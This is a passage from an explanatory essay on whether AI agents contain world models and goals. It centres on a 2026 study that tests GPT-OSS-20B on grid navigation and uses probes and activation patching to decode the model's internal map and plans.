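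Adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. If two variables always change together, an agent can often plan for any goal without knowing which one affects the other, but it needs to know this when something interferes with one of them. The original proof covers only fully observed environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses this restriction.

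### Maps inside a language model

All these methods treat the system as a black box. Richens and colleagues note that this approach can underestimate what an agent knows, because an agent with a good model of its environment may still plan badly. Researchers who can examine the system's internals may be able to distinguish ignorance, bad planning and indifference.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square one move at a time, and it could read the whole grid as text. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from open floors to mazes. The experimenters used 10 grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the model 10 times on each grid.

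All of the model's moves were optimal on open floors, but only 66.6% were optimal in the mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. These changes alter the model's input but not the effects of its moves, so a fixed rule that maps grids to moves could also pass these tests.

Another test comes closer to a mechanism intervention. In one grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model needed a key, which it fetched in every run. When the experimenters removed the door, the key became useless, and the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. Its behaviour therefore depended on whether the key was useful. Because the model could see from the text whether there was a door, this is the same kind of adaptation as the robot mouse's response to the note, and the two drawings apply here too.

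The key still had some attraction. In the grid without a door, 75% of the model's wrong moves took it towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A slight preference for keys would explain the choice of route just as well, since picking up the key required no detour.

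They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square held a wall, the goal, the model itself or nothing. The best probe was right for about 70% of squares, and up to 75.7% on one grid size, where a simpler, linear probe reached only 39.1%. The best probe usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but located the walls less precisely.

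Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map that the probe had decoded. On average, 57.9% of them would have been. The figure was 88.4% in the emptier grids with some walls and 37.4% in the mazes. Limited ability can therefore look like the lack of a goal. A model that moves away from the goal because it represents the goal in the wrong place may be as goal-directed as one that reaches it.

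The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often such a match would happen by chance. There are only four moves, and on open ground two of them are often optimal, so a mistaken move has a fair chance of being optimal on an inaccurate map. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one at every grid size, which suggests that the probe missed some of what the model used. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal explained more of the moves, but would also make moves unrelated to the map easier to explain.

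Another probe tested for plans. It predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activity before the reasoning and 66.5% from activity just after it, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted the next five moves correctly at most 7.3% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. But the map became harder to read after the reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%.

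### Which ties internal evidence can break

This evidence is most clearly useful for distinguishing a system that can't reach its goal from one that isn't trying to. Behaviour alone often doesn't distinguish the two, and the same problem arises with a rat that keeps pressing a lever after long training. If the system's mistakes follow from errors in its own map, incompetence is the better explanation. The results for grids with a few walls support this explanation much more than the results for mazes do.

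Internal evidence can also count against a lookup table. A table from grids to moves doesn't need a map or a plan several moves long, so finding both would suggest that the system works out its answers, and that this work happens inside the system and not only in the process that made it. But a probe can find information that the system never uses. The text already contains the positions of the walls and the goal, so it would be unsurprising to find some trace of them in the network.

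To show that the model uses its map, an experimenter has to change the map and see whether the moves change. Arghal and colleagues tried this by replacing some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the positions where the model read the grid or was about to answer. Replacing one layer at the positions that the probes had read did not change the moves. They call these experiments preliminary, and it remains unclear whether the decoded map guides the model at all.

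Richens and Everitt describe such an experiment by Li and colleagues, on a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the experimenters changed the network's internal record of the board, its predictions changed to match the new position, even for positions outside its training data. This is good evidence that the network used the record. To test the robot mouse in the same way, experimenters would change its internal estimate of how slippery the ice is, without changing the note or the ice, and check whether it turned left.

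Even if such a test succeeded, it would not show what the robot wants. A robot that seeks cheese and one that tries to avoid it but always picks the worst action for that aim could share the same estimate of the ice and both turn left. The probes of GPT-OSS-20B have a similar limit, because the experimenters supplied the label "goal" when they trained the probes. The probes show roughly where the model places the goal square, but not whether it values reaching that square. They also don't show whether the model took the useless key out of habit or because it valued keys.
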